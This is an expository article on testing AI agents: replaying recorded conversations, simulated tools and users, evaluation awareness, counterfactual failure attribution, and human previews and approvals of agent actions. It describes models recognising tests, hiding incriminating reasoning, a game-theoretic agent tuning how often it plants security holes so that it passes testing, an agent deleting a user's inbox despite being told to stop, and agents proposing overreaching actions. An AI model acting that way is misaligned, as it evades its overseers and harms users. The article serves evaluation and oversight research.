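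The method still gives rough estimates when the conversations are old and public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. In the main study's comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Outsiders can therefore run a rough version of the test, which they could not do with Waymo's crashes.

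Outsiders also need a grader for the responses. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge responses from 15 models made by four companies, and acknowledged that the judge might be "marking its own homework". When they repeated the comparison with another judge, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But the second judge, o3, is also an OpenAI model, so both may favor answers from OpenAI models.

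WildChat was much less useful for revealing misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such conversations will rarely reveal the ways an agent misbehaves when it edits files and runs programs.

### Imitating the agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the test must supply a result for each command the new model issues. OpenAI usually cannot restore every file, website and database to its earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

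The solution is to have a second language model make up the tool's result. ToolEmu, a 2023 research system, tested agents this way. Williams and colleagues applied the idea to about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of work that GPT-5.4 had done, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' results.

The simulator was unconvincing on its own, so the researchers gave it the original record, which let it return the same answer when a command was repeated. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where it could actually run commands. It could look up how tools had responded in other conversations and had read-only access to network services.

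They then showed a judge, again based on GPT-5.4, a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated ending passed as real 11.6% of the time with no aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

A simulated result can look real and still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a program passed its tests when the real program would have crashed, the agent then behaves as it would after a success. Comparing the simulation's rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own work, the simulated rates were close to the real ones, roughly within the margin of error. That is encouraging, but a model redoing its own work is the easiest case. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when a new model takes a different path, and the developer most wants to see those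 different choices.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, the drop in flags may be partly due to misbehaviour they missed.

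### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so researchers try to measure this *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. Depending on the type of test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as evaluations. It also labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations. Many of these mislabelled conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

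Traditional tests are easy to spot because they contain exam-style questions or ask for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations lack these clues, and GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of them as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations.

In that experiment, however, GPT-5.2 was answering its own past users. In an actual forecast, the new model continues conversations begun by a different model and might notice that the earlier answers are not in its style. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't matter much. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it wrote that it was being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 in real use, though these figures exclude any cases where it recognized an evaluation without writing so.

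A model can also reason about who is checking its work without deciding whether it is in a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this "metagaming", after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose a move in it. For example, one model that had been told not to use code considered whether anyone would see that it had used it.

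Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that such reasoning became more common while OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. In one scenario about falsifying records, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to keep quiet about the checking.

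Metagaming was rare in real use. Human reviewers checked the flagged responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of all responses in the sample.

### Why it matters whether the agent can tell

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, can show how much less useful a test is when the agent recognises it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and learn what it will do. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a *simulation problem* in which a tester puts an agent through a decision, possibly several times, and releases it only if it behaves well each time. The agent can't tell the tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests. A language model can fit this description,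 because a developer can start every test with a fresh copy.

The mathematics applies whether or not the agent has intentions. Volkswagen's diesel cars had none, but their software recognised emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that a company tests 1,000 times and then uses 10,000 times. Suppose a misaligned assistant plants a security hole in 1% of its tasks, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing every test is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

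A strategic assistant would be more careful. It can't tell tests from real tasks, so it has to plant holes with the same probability *p* in both. If it gains one point for each hole it plants after release and nothing otherwise, it will choose the *p* that maximises

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p*

The first part is the assistant's chance of passing, and the second is its average gain per task afterwards. The assistant's best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. It then passes 37% of the time, so the company has a good chance of catching it. If it passes, it plants about ten holes in its 10,000 tasks and behaves well in the rest.

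More tests would hardly improve the chance of catching this assistant, because it would respond by misbehaving less. But this assistant loses nothing by behaving well after release, whereas the misaligned agent in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) would rather not be released at all than behave well. If that agent gains nine points from a harmful act after release, loses one from a proper act, and gets nothing if it stays unreleased, the paper's formula gives the second column of percentages below.

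| Number of tests | Chance of passing if good behaviour costs nothing | Chance of passing if good behaviour costs a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 39% | 13% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.001% |

The agent in the last column would lose by being released if it behaved well more than nine times in ten. To avoid that loss, it must misbehave at least one time in ten, and an agent that misbehaves that often will almost certainly do so at least once in 100 tests.

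All of this fails if the agent can recognise a test. A bad agent could then behave perfectly in 1,000 tests and plant a flaw in every real task. Since a good agent would also pass every test, passing is not evidence that an agent is good or bad, just as the shop manager's first ten refunds could not show whether the manager was following the date rule or the anger rule.

Most real agents will fall somewhere between these extremes, and whether tests can catch them depends on which clues they have. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that sometimes sees a clue found only in real use. It can behave well until that clue appears, so no number of tests will catch it. If the clues instead appear only in tests, the agent may misbehave whenever it sees none, so a test without a clue can catch it. Chen and colleagues show that repeated testing still works with partial clues, provided that every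 clue the agent might see in real use also appears often enough in the tests.

Replayed conversations may not meet that condition, because they are always out of date. A sample collected last month cannot include a user's message about this morning's news. An agent that waited for such a message before misbehaving would pass every replay. Nobody has reported a model doing this, but GPT-5.2's 5.1% result does not rule it out, because the detector checked for signs of a test, not for proof of real use.

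The tester's rule for release also matters. OpenAI does not reject a model over a single lie, and few models, if any, would pass if it did. Chen and colleagues found that if a tester accepts any agent that behaves well in a given share of many tests, a misaligned agent may do best by behaving well only slightly more often than required. Tewolde and colleagues add that an agent tested in several kinds of situation may behave well in one for a chance to misbehave in another. The model of repeated tests therefore fits an agent that plants security holes better than a chatbot that occasionally invents a fact, because one proven case of planting a hole would stop the release.

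### Failures too rare to sample

Even a model that never notices a test can have faults that the sample is too small to show. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. In a sample of one million, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, the simulation would contain no example of it more than nine times out of ten. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures every day.

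If a failure happens once in every N conversations on average, a sample of about 3N conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sheahan and Carroll's 100,000 conversations were therefore enough for a failure that happens about three times in 100,000. A failure that happens once in ten million would take about 30 million conversations, and one example might not be enough for anyone to notice. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. To be confident of seeing ten cases, they needed a sample large enough to contain about 20 on average, which means 200 million conversations for a one-in-ten-million failure.

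A developer who knows where failures are likely needs to replay far fewer conversations. Suppose all the failures happen in the 1% of conversations that involve passwords, at a rate of one in 100,000. A million of those conversations should then contain about ten failures, and multiplying their failure rate by 1% gives the rate for the whole service. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions, but sampling only conversations that involve passwords would miss failures unrelated to them.

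No sample of old conversations will help with failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked. For example, people seldom ask a chatbot to manage their bank account until it can. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as a supplement to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

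## Replaying recorded agent sessions with one thing changed

Researchers re-run a single recorded session with one thing changed to answer questions such as which agent suits a developer's work, or which of an agent's dozens of actions spoiled a task. They either give the same work to a different agent, or keep the agent and replace one of its actions. OpenAI's replay of past conversations estimates how often a new model will misbehave across millions of conversations, but it can't answer these questions.

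### Giving the same work to another agent

In a typical session with a coding agent, the user asks for a change, objects to part of the result, and then asks for something else. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) explains why resending those messages to a new agent doesn't work. Suppose the recorded agent committed its changes (saved them to the project's history) too early, and the user complained. A new agent that waited would receive a complaint about something it hadn't done.

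In an earlier system, SWE-Together, a language model chooses when to send each recorded message, but the messages' content and order stay as recorded. When a new agent takes a different path, often none of the messages fit. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 96% of SWE-Together's replays had at least one point where the real user had stepped in but the simulated user let the agent continue.

SWE-WhatIf uses the recording to list what the user wanted. Each *intent* is an outcome or information she wanted, such as a repaired bug. Its *criteria* are what would satisfy her, such as a repair that doesn't skip the failing test. Its *conditions* are what led her to raise or drop the request. After each turn by the new agent, a language model judges which criteria and conditions the agent has met. Ordinary code updates the list, and then a language model writes the next reply in the user's style.

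In one recorded session, a user wanted a command to print its help text when somebody typed an argument without a flag (an option specifying what the argument refers to). A review of the finished change suggested adding a short hint explaining why the help text appeared, and the user asked for the hint if it was a small job. The simulated version of this user therefore asks for a hint only if a review suggests one. In one replay, the new agent's command printed the help text even with the flag, and the simulated user objected. The agent's review then suggested no hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay with the same agent, the review suggested a hint and the simulated user asked for it.

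The conditions roughly describe the user's reasons, so a replay can keep those reasons fixed while the agent changes. But a language model inferred the conditions from her messages, and it treats any result she didn't object to as one she accepted, although she may just have given up. The simulated user also can't react to anything without a precedent in the recording. For example, if the user never mentioned code comments, the simulated user won't react when the new agent fills the code with them.

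### How closely the simulated user follows the real one

Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 sessions. A language model rated, from 0 to 100, how similar its replies were to the real user's in content and style. When the simulator wrote one reply to the real conversation, it scored 53.2. When it wrote three in a row, building on its own earlier replies, it scored 44.9. The second figure covers only 71 sessions, most of them longer, but similarity also fell among sessions of similar length. Similarity may fall further in replays with more than three simulated replies.

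Another test checked whether the simulator favours an agent the user would have preferred. One agent had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and another had instructions to avoid them. Each replay's score combined success with the effort the user had to make:

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs seven messages after the opening request where the real user sent five, it scores 80 × 6/8 = 60. In SWE-WhatIf's replays, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. With SWE-Together's simulator, it won 55.6%, which was not significantly better than chance. But in 52% of SWE-WhatIf's replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

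### Sixteen people review their own sessions

Kim and colleagues then recruited 16 people who use coding agents. Each supplied one of their own sessions and predicted how three named agents would rank on it. They read the three replays side by side without knowing which agent was which, and ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten of those chose a different favourite. They marked 49% of the simulated replies "Sounds like me", 38% "Partly" and 13% "Not like me". Five found the simulated user too formal or wordy, and three said it kept insisting on something they would have let go.

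Fourteen out of 16 is close to what chance would produce. There are six ways to rank three agents, so a person who made the second ranking at random would change the order five times in six. Among 16 such people, about 13 would change their ranking and about 11 would have a new favourite. The study therefore shows that people's predictions bore little relation to what they preferred after reading the replays, but it doesn't show that the new rankings were better. To test that, researchers could have participants work with all three agents for a few weeks and see which ranking better matched their preferences afterwards.

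The most common lesson, which 12 participants mentioned, was that a smaller and cheaper model was good enough for their session. The replays were a weak test of this because each lasted at most three turns, and a smaller model may fall behind later. The agents also worked in a copy of the project rebuilt from the files the original agent had read or written, without network access or the extra software the project relied on.

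Which agent is best may also depend on how the user works. When Kim and colleagues ran five models on 58 public sessions, GPT-6 Sol ranked first on sessions where none of the user's requests depended on something that came up during the session, such as a failing test, and fourth on sessions where some did.

### Simulated customers

Language models that play customers tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. If simulated customers never get angry, a manager would struggle to discover that her refund agent gives in to customers who do.

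*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated how well agents did with people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

The Brazilian digital bank Nubank nevertheless uses simulated customers to choose which versions of its support agents to try on real ones. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Screen Before You Serve*. Developers state what a change should improve and set a criterion in advance. They run the old and new versions with the same mix of simulated customers, and the new version goes to a live trial only if it meets the criterion. For an agent that handles bank cards, the developers wanted to reduce needless transfers to human staff. The first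 version made such transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations, and the chosen revision made them in 16.0%.

In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the revised agent than with Nubank's older card-delivery agent. The revised agent's recommendation score, on a scale from −100 to 100, was about 37 points higher. These large gains don't confirm the simulation's forecast, because the simulation compared the revised agent with its own first version rather than with the older agent, which handled fewer kinds of request.

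Four versions of the older agent allow a more direct check because all four had served real customers. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high. With only four versions, though, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in four.

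The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Experts who read a mixture of real and simulated conversations recognised 35 of the 50 simulated ones. The simulation also replaced the bank's own systems with a language model, which invented the result when the agent tried to look up or change an account. The test therefore couldn't show whether the real systems would respond correctly and in time, or what lasting effects the agent's actions would have. For example, an agent might order two replacement cards because the first order was slow to register. Nubank leaves such problems to be found in the live trial, where they may affect a small number of customers.

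### The contested "decisive step"

Replacing the whole agent can show which agent does better, but a developer with a failed session usually wants to know what went wrong in it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling these errors in 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. They worked from the logs, so they had to imagine what each correction would have done.

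Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of these cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own decisive error. In five, the fault lay between two agents, for example when one gave an impossible instruction and the other responded by clicking something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

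Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures and found an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped too soon. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent stopped, which is at or near the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading anything, matched between 67% and 96% of the labels they tested it against. A reviewer could therefore match most such labels without understanding the failures.

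Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that finding the cause of a failure requires changing the suspected cause and running the agent again, because reading a finished record cannot separate what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it.

### Replacing one action

*ReplayRCA* tests a diagnosis in this way. Its agents do office work for a simulated online shop, looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. A diagnoser reads the full record of a failed run, chooses one step and proposes one action to take there instead. The test then has four stages:

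1. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step. It repeats every earlier action and checks that each result matches the record.
2. It carries out the proposed action.
3. The same agent continues on its own. The software runs this continuation five times and counts the successes.
4. The software does the same with the agent's original action in place of the proposed one. This is the *placebo*.

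The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = (successes with the new action ÷ 5) − (successes with the placebo ÷ 5)

In one task, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It got the refunds right, but its email to the customer failed the check. Thirteen language models diagnosed this run, and the table shows three of their proposals.

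| Diagnoser | Proposed action | Successes with it | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Gemini replaced a correct refund with a wrong one, which made the run fail, although the agent recovered without help in three of the five placebo continuations. The diagnoser can't pass advice to the agent, because the software deletes explanations and shortens other text before the agent continues.

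### Luck and the placebo

The placebo is necessary because agents don't fail in the same way every time. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-ran 536 failed tasks from the beginning in *Repair or Resample?*. Even with the language model's randomness setting at zero, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. When they reproduced the run up to a chosen point and let the agents continue from there, the same failure recurred 81% of the time. A run that succeeds after a correction may therefore have succeeded by luck.

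Luck matters more when a method requires only one success across multiple tries. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. Suppose an agent would recover by itself 20% of the time, and the method tries five useless replacements once each. About two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), at least one try will succeed and the method will blame a harmless step.

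*ReplayRCA* included a control that chose a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, but subtracting the placebo's success rate left the control with a score of −0.6 points. With only five runs on each side, any one score is still very noisy. If the agent recovers 20% of the time whatever the diagnoser does, a useless correction will score +40 or more about one time in nine, but +80 or more only about once in 430. Averages over many failures are much more reliable.

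The other requirement is an exact restoration, which is harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved identically to one another, but they departed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have exposed the problem. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed, and saving that position too removed every difference. *ReplayRCA* avoids this problem because nothing in its shop happens by chance, but a real shop has changing stock and other customers.

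### How well models repaired 62 failures

The 13 models diagnosed 62 failures, which came from smaller agents that tended to fail the same task repeatedly. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), but no two models differed significantly after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five failures, some of which may need more than one correction.

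Agreement with other models was again a poor guide to the quality of a diagnosis. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models chose most often. This was the highest rate of any diagnoser, so Astra would have ranked first if the most common choice had counted as correct, but it ranked eighth for causal repair. Blaming the last step also no longer helped. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final action of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

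Four models also watched the same failing runs live and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. Sol's causal repair was +45.2 points when it reviewed the runs afterwards but +30.6 points live, while the other three models showed no significant difference. Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of 25 that were going to succeed, so it mainly had trouble choosing when to act and what to do. In 81% of its interventions on the failing runs, it made the agent look something up, often early, and the agent could still make its mistake later. In 40% of the runs, Sol intervened before the step it named in its later diagnosis.

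A diagnoser who reviews a run afterwards knows that it failed and how it ended, and this knowledge may matter as much to people as to models. But all the diagnosers and live supervisors in *ReplayRCA* were language models, and nobody has reported how human reviewers do on the same failures. The work would be tiring, since a failed run averaged 66 steps and a live supervisor had to consider about 17 irreversible actions per run.

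The closest evidence about people comes from *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026). Two software developers looked for the earliest decisive error in each of 102 failures by coding agents. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For 30 randomly chosen failures, the annotators wrote a correction for the labelled step and let the agent continue, and the agent succeeded every time. However, *TrajAudit* describes no placebo. The corrections could also include a new diagnosis or plan, so in some cases the person may have done the hardest part of the task for the agent.

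### Repairs that leave the cause in place

If changing a step fixes a failed run, the change was sufficient, but the failure may have begun elsewhere. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy would fix the run, and so would correcting the amount, so both diagnoses earn credit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore records the origin of a failure, the earliest deviation that led to it, separately from the decisive step. Ma and colleagues likewise found that several changes could each fix the same failed task.

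The shop's refund agent refused a calm customer who was entitled to her money. If the manager replays that moment with a payment in place of the refusal, the customer gets her refund in every continuation and never gets it with the placebo, so causal repair would be +100 points. But the agent still decides by tone and will refuse the next calm customer too. The manager learned about this rule by changing the wording of a message and letting the agent decide.

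*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also leaves the decision to the agent, having it choose again at the suspected step and measuring how the outcomes shift. This shows whether the choice made there mattered. So far its validation has used artificial examples with known causes. To find out what the choice depended on, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the agent's surroundings and changing only the history it sees.

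In one experiment, researchers presented the same false statement to models either as the model's own earlier thought or as coming from another source, such as a user or a tool. Models openly corrected the statement far more often when it came from another source, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Since the wording was identical, the difference came from the apparent source. A reviewer who saw only the record where the statement appeared as the model's own thought could easily have concluded that the model didn't know it was false.

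## Previewing an agent's actions before approving them

Many agents that use computers or write code show the user what they are about to do and wait for approval, because replaying a failed session can show which step destroyed a user's files but can't restore them. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In some, an agent had wiped an entire drive or destroyed irreplaceable personal documents.

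The software has to enforce the pause for approval, because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

### A plan, a command and a list of files

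Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old files from a folder called Reports. Before acting, the agent could show her a plan, the exact command it would run, or the effects that command would have.

| Preview | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Plan | Find files in Reports that are more than a year old, delete them, and report the space saved |
| Command | `find Reports -delete -mtime +365` |
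| Effects | 1,400 files to delete, including one saved this morning |

The agent's plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before any work begins. She may have wanted her files moved to an archive, or she may notice that the plan includes no backup. But the plan doesn't show how the agent will carry out each step.

The command contains a serious mistake. `find` works through its instructions from left to right, so here it deletes each file before checking its age. With the deletion at the end, it would remove only files unchanged for more than 365 days. An experienced programmer might notice the wrong order, but most users would not, and nothing in the plan indicated it.

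Anyone who knows the folder can spot the mistake in the list of effects. The list would be useful even if the command were corrected, because it might include a lease that the user signed three years ago and still needs. The lease is more than a year old, so neither the plan nor the command would look wrong. She would have to see its name to remember that she wants to keep it.

A list of effects may not show that a spreadsheet elsewhere depends on one of the files, and few people will read 1,400 names. The list can also be hard to produce. Software can search for files without deleting them, but it can't find out how a customer will respond to an email without sending it. If a language model makes up the expected result, as in OpenAI's simulated tools, the preview may look right but be wrong.

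Designers can combine these previews. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 agents and treated several choices as separate: whether to preview the next step, present the whole plan, let the user edit it, and ask permission for high-impact actions. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser, lets people edit its plan before it starts and asks for approval before doing anything irreversible.

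### Testing the judgement and testing the deletion

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more freedom in steps, distinguishes two kinds of test. *Staged mode* shows what the workflow would do. *Shadow evaluation* tests whether the workflow's whole process for making real changes works, using a target that nobody depends on. This differs from the shadow runs in hospitals, where nobody carried out the system's decisions.

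For the Reports folder, staged mode would produce a list of the files to delete, and shadow evaluation would delete them from a copy of the folder. The deletion might fail because the agent lacks permission to remove some files or because two copies of the agent are working on the folder at once, and the list would not reveal either problem. GitHub says staged mode is usually enough when the main doubt is about the workflow's judgement, and recommends shadow evaluation when the changes themselves need testing.

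GitHub also advises teams to save the workflow's predictions when it makes them, rather than reconstruct them from logs later, and to record who made each subsequent correction. If a deleted file is back in the folder a week later, the user may have restored it because the agent was wrong, or a backup program may have restored it automatically, which would not be evidence about the agent's judgement.

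### Rehearsing a robot's plan

A robot's mistakes can break things, so a user can preview its actions in a simulator instead of the copied folder. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a pair of robot arms that do kitchen tasks. A user types a request, such as putting everything on the table into a box. A camera locates the objects, and a language model writes a plan of actions such as "pick" and "pour". The user can open each action to see its smaller movements, such as closing the gripper.

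She then watches the plan in a simulator that models the physics of the objects and the path of the arms. If the robot drops a bowl at the edge of a bin, for example, she can see whether it lands inside. She can step through the plan, reorder it, change a position or rephrase the request, and run the simulation again before the real robot moves. The software also makes some corrections before she sees the plan, such as raising an arm's path to clear an object.

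Schroder and colleagues had 35 people plan a kitchen task with three versions of the interface. People felt more in control and found the robot more transparent with the full system than with a version that neither showed the plan nor let them edit it. But a person can feel in control and still approve a bad plan, and the simulation may not match the real kitchen. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works in reality.

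### Reasonable steps, wrong answers

People often miss errors even when they can see an agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies are mostly about checking finished work, but the material was a plan, a list of steps and screenshots, much like a preview.

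Participants in the initial study ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to an aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The result for a summary of the answer with citations was in between. Participants saw each display with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

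Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But the agent's reasoning matched this person's own only in outline, and the error was in how the agent had carried out a step.

In the last study, the researchers added the checklist to Magentic-UI's display and compared this version with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each version, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) with the original and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the checklist. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the whole improvement came from accepting two more right answers with the checklist.

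Participants found errors faster with the checklist, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the original display. The checklist may have encouraged this confidence, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which gave them an independent answer but meant the agent saved them little work.

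### Watching the agent instead of the page

Overseeing an agent can also narrow what a person looks at. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites, each with a different manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording or skip the rest of it, and skipping counted as rejecting the agent's actions.

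People avoided the manipulation more often with Operator than alone on ten of the sites, equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text counts the four ties as improvements.) But these figures reflect both Operator's skill and the viewer's. In an earlier test without viewers, Operator had avoided the manipulation on 11 sites, so a viewer who saw the same behaviour only had to let it continue. On the other five, where Operator had stopped to ask the user, people avoided the manipulation an average of 54% of the time when overseeing it and 33% when working alone.

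Oversight therefore seems to have helped where it was needed, though only about 11 people saw each site in each condition. Participants often ended a task because the agent had done something they didn't expect, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Comparing the agent's action with what they thought it should do protected them even when they hadn't noticed the manipulation.

Users tended to accept the agent's choices when nothing surprised them. Several looked only at the product it had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." A person shopping alone compares several products before choosing, but when an agent shows her its choice first, she may only check that it is acceptable.

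### Approving what nobody asked for

Yan measured how often people approve actions that go beyond their request. In a preregistered experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and payments. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

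One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked about everything | Model chose what to ask | Own rules |
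|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Their difference from the group with model review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, but the pattern was similar among those assigned at random.

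The rules failed mainly because they left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group, and participants had approved 133 of them. Yan's data can't show why this group approved so readily, and the group's prompts covered only the actions that people had chosen to be asked about. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

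People may welcome an action they didn't request, so approving such an action isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But participants had also said beforehand what the agent should be allowed to do. The group with rules later received prompts for 56 overreaching actions that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24.

The group that reviewed every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach, so an approval multiplied the odds that an action was necessary by about 2.3 (0.94/0.40). A refusal was much more informative, multiplying the odds that an action was overreach by about ten (0.60/0.06). About one in five of the actions the group approved was still overreach. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. If someone approves everything, the ratio is 1, and their approvals give no information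 about whether an action was necessary.

### Where the figure of one in three comes from

People who approve an agent's commands miss about a third of the dangerous ones, according to a widely repeated claim. The claim appears to come from a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player approved one threat in three.

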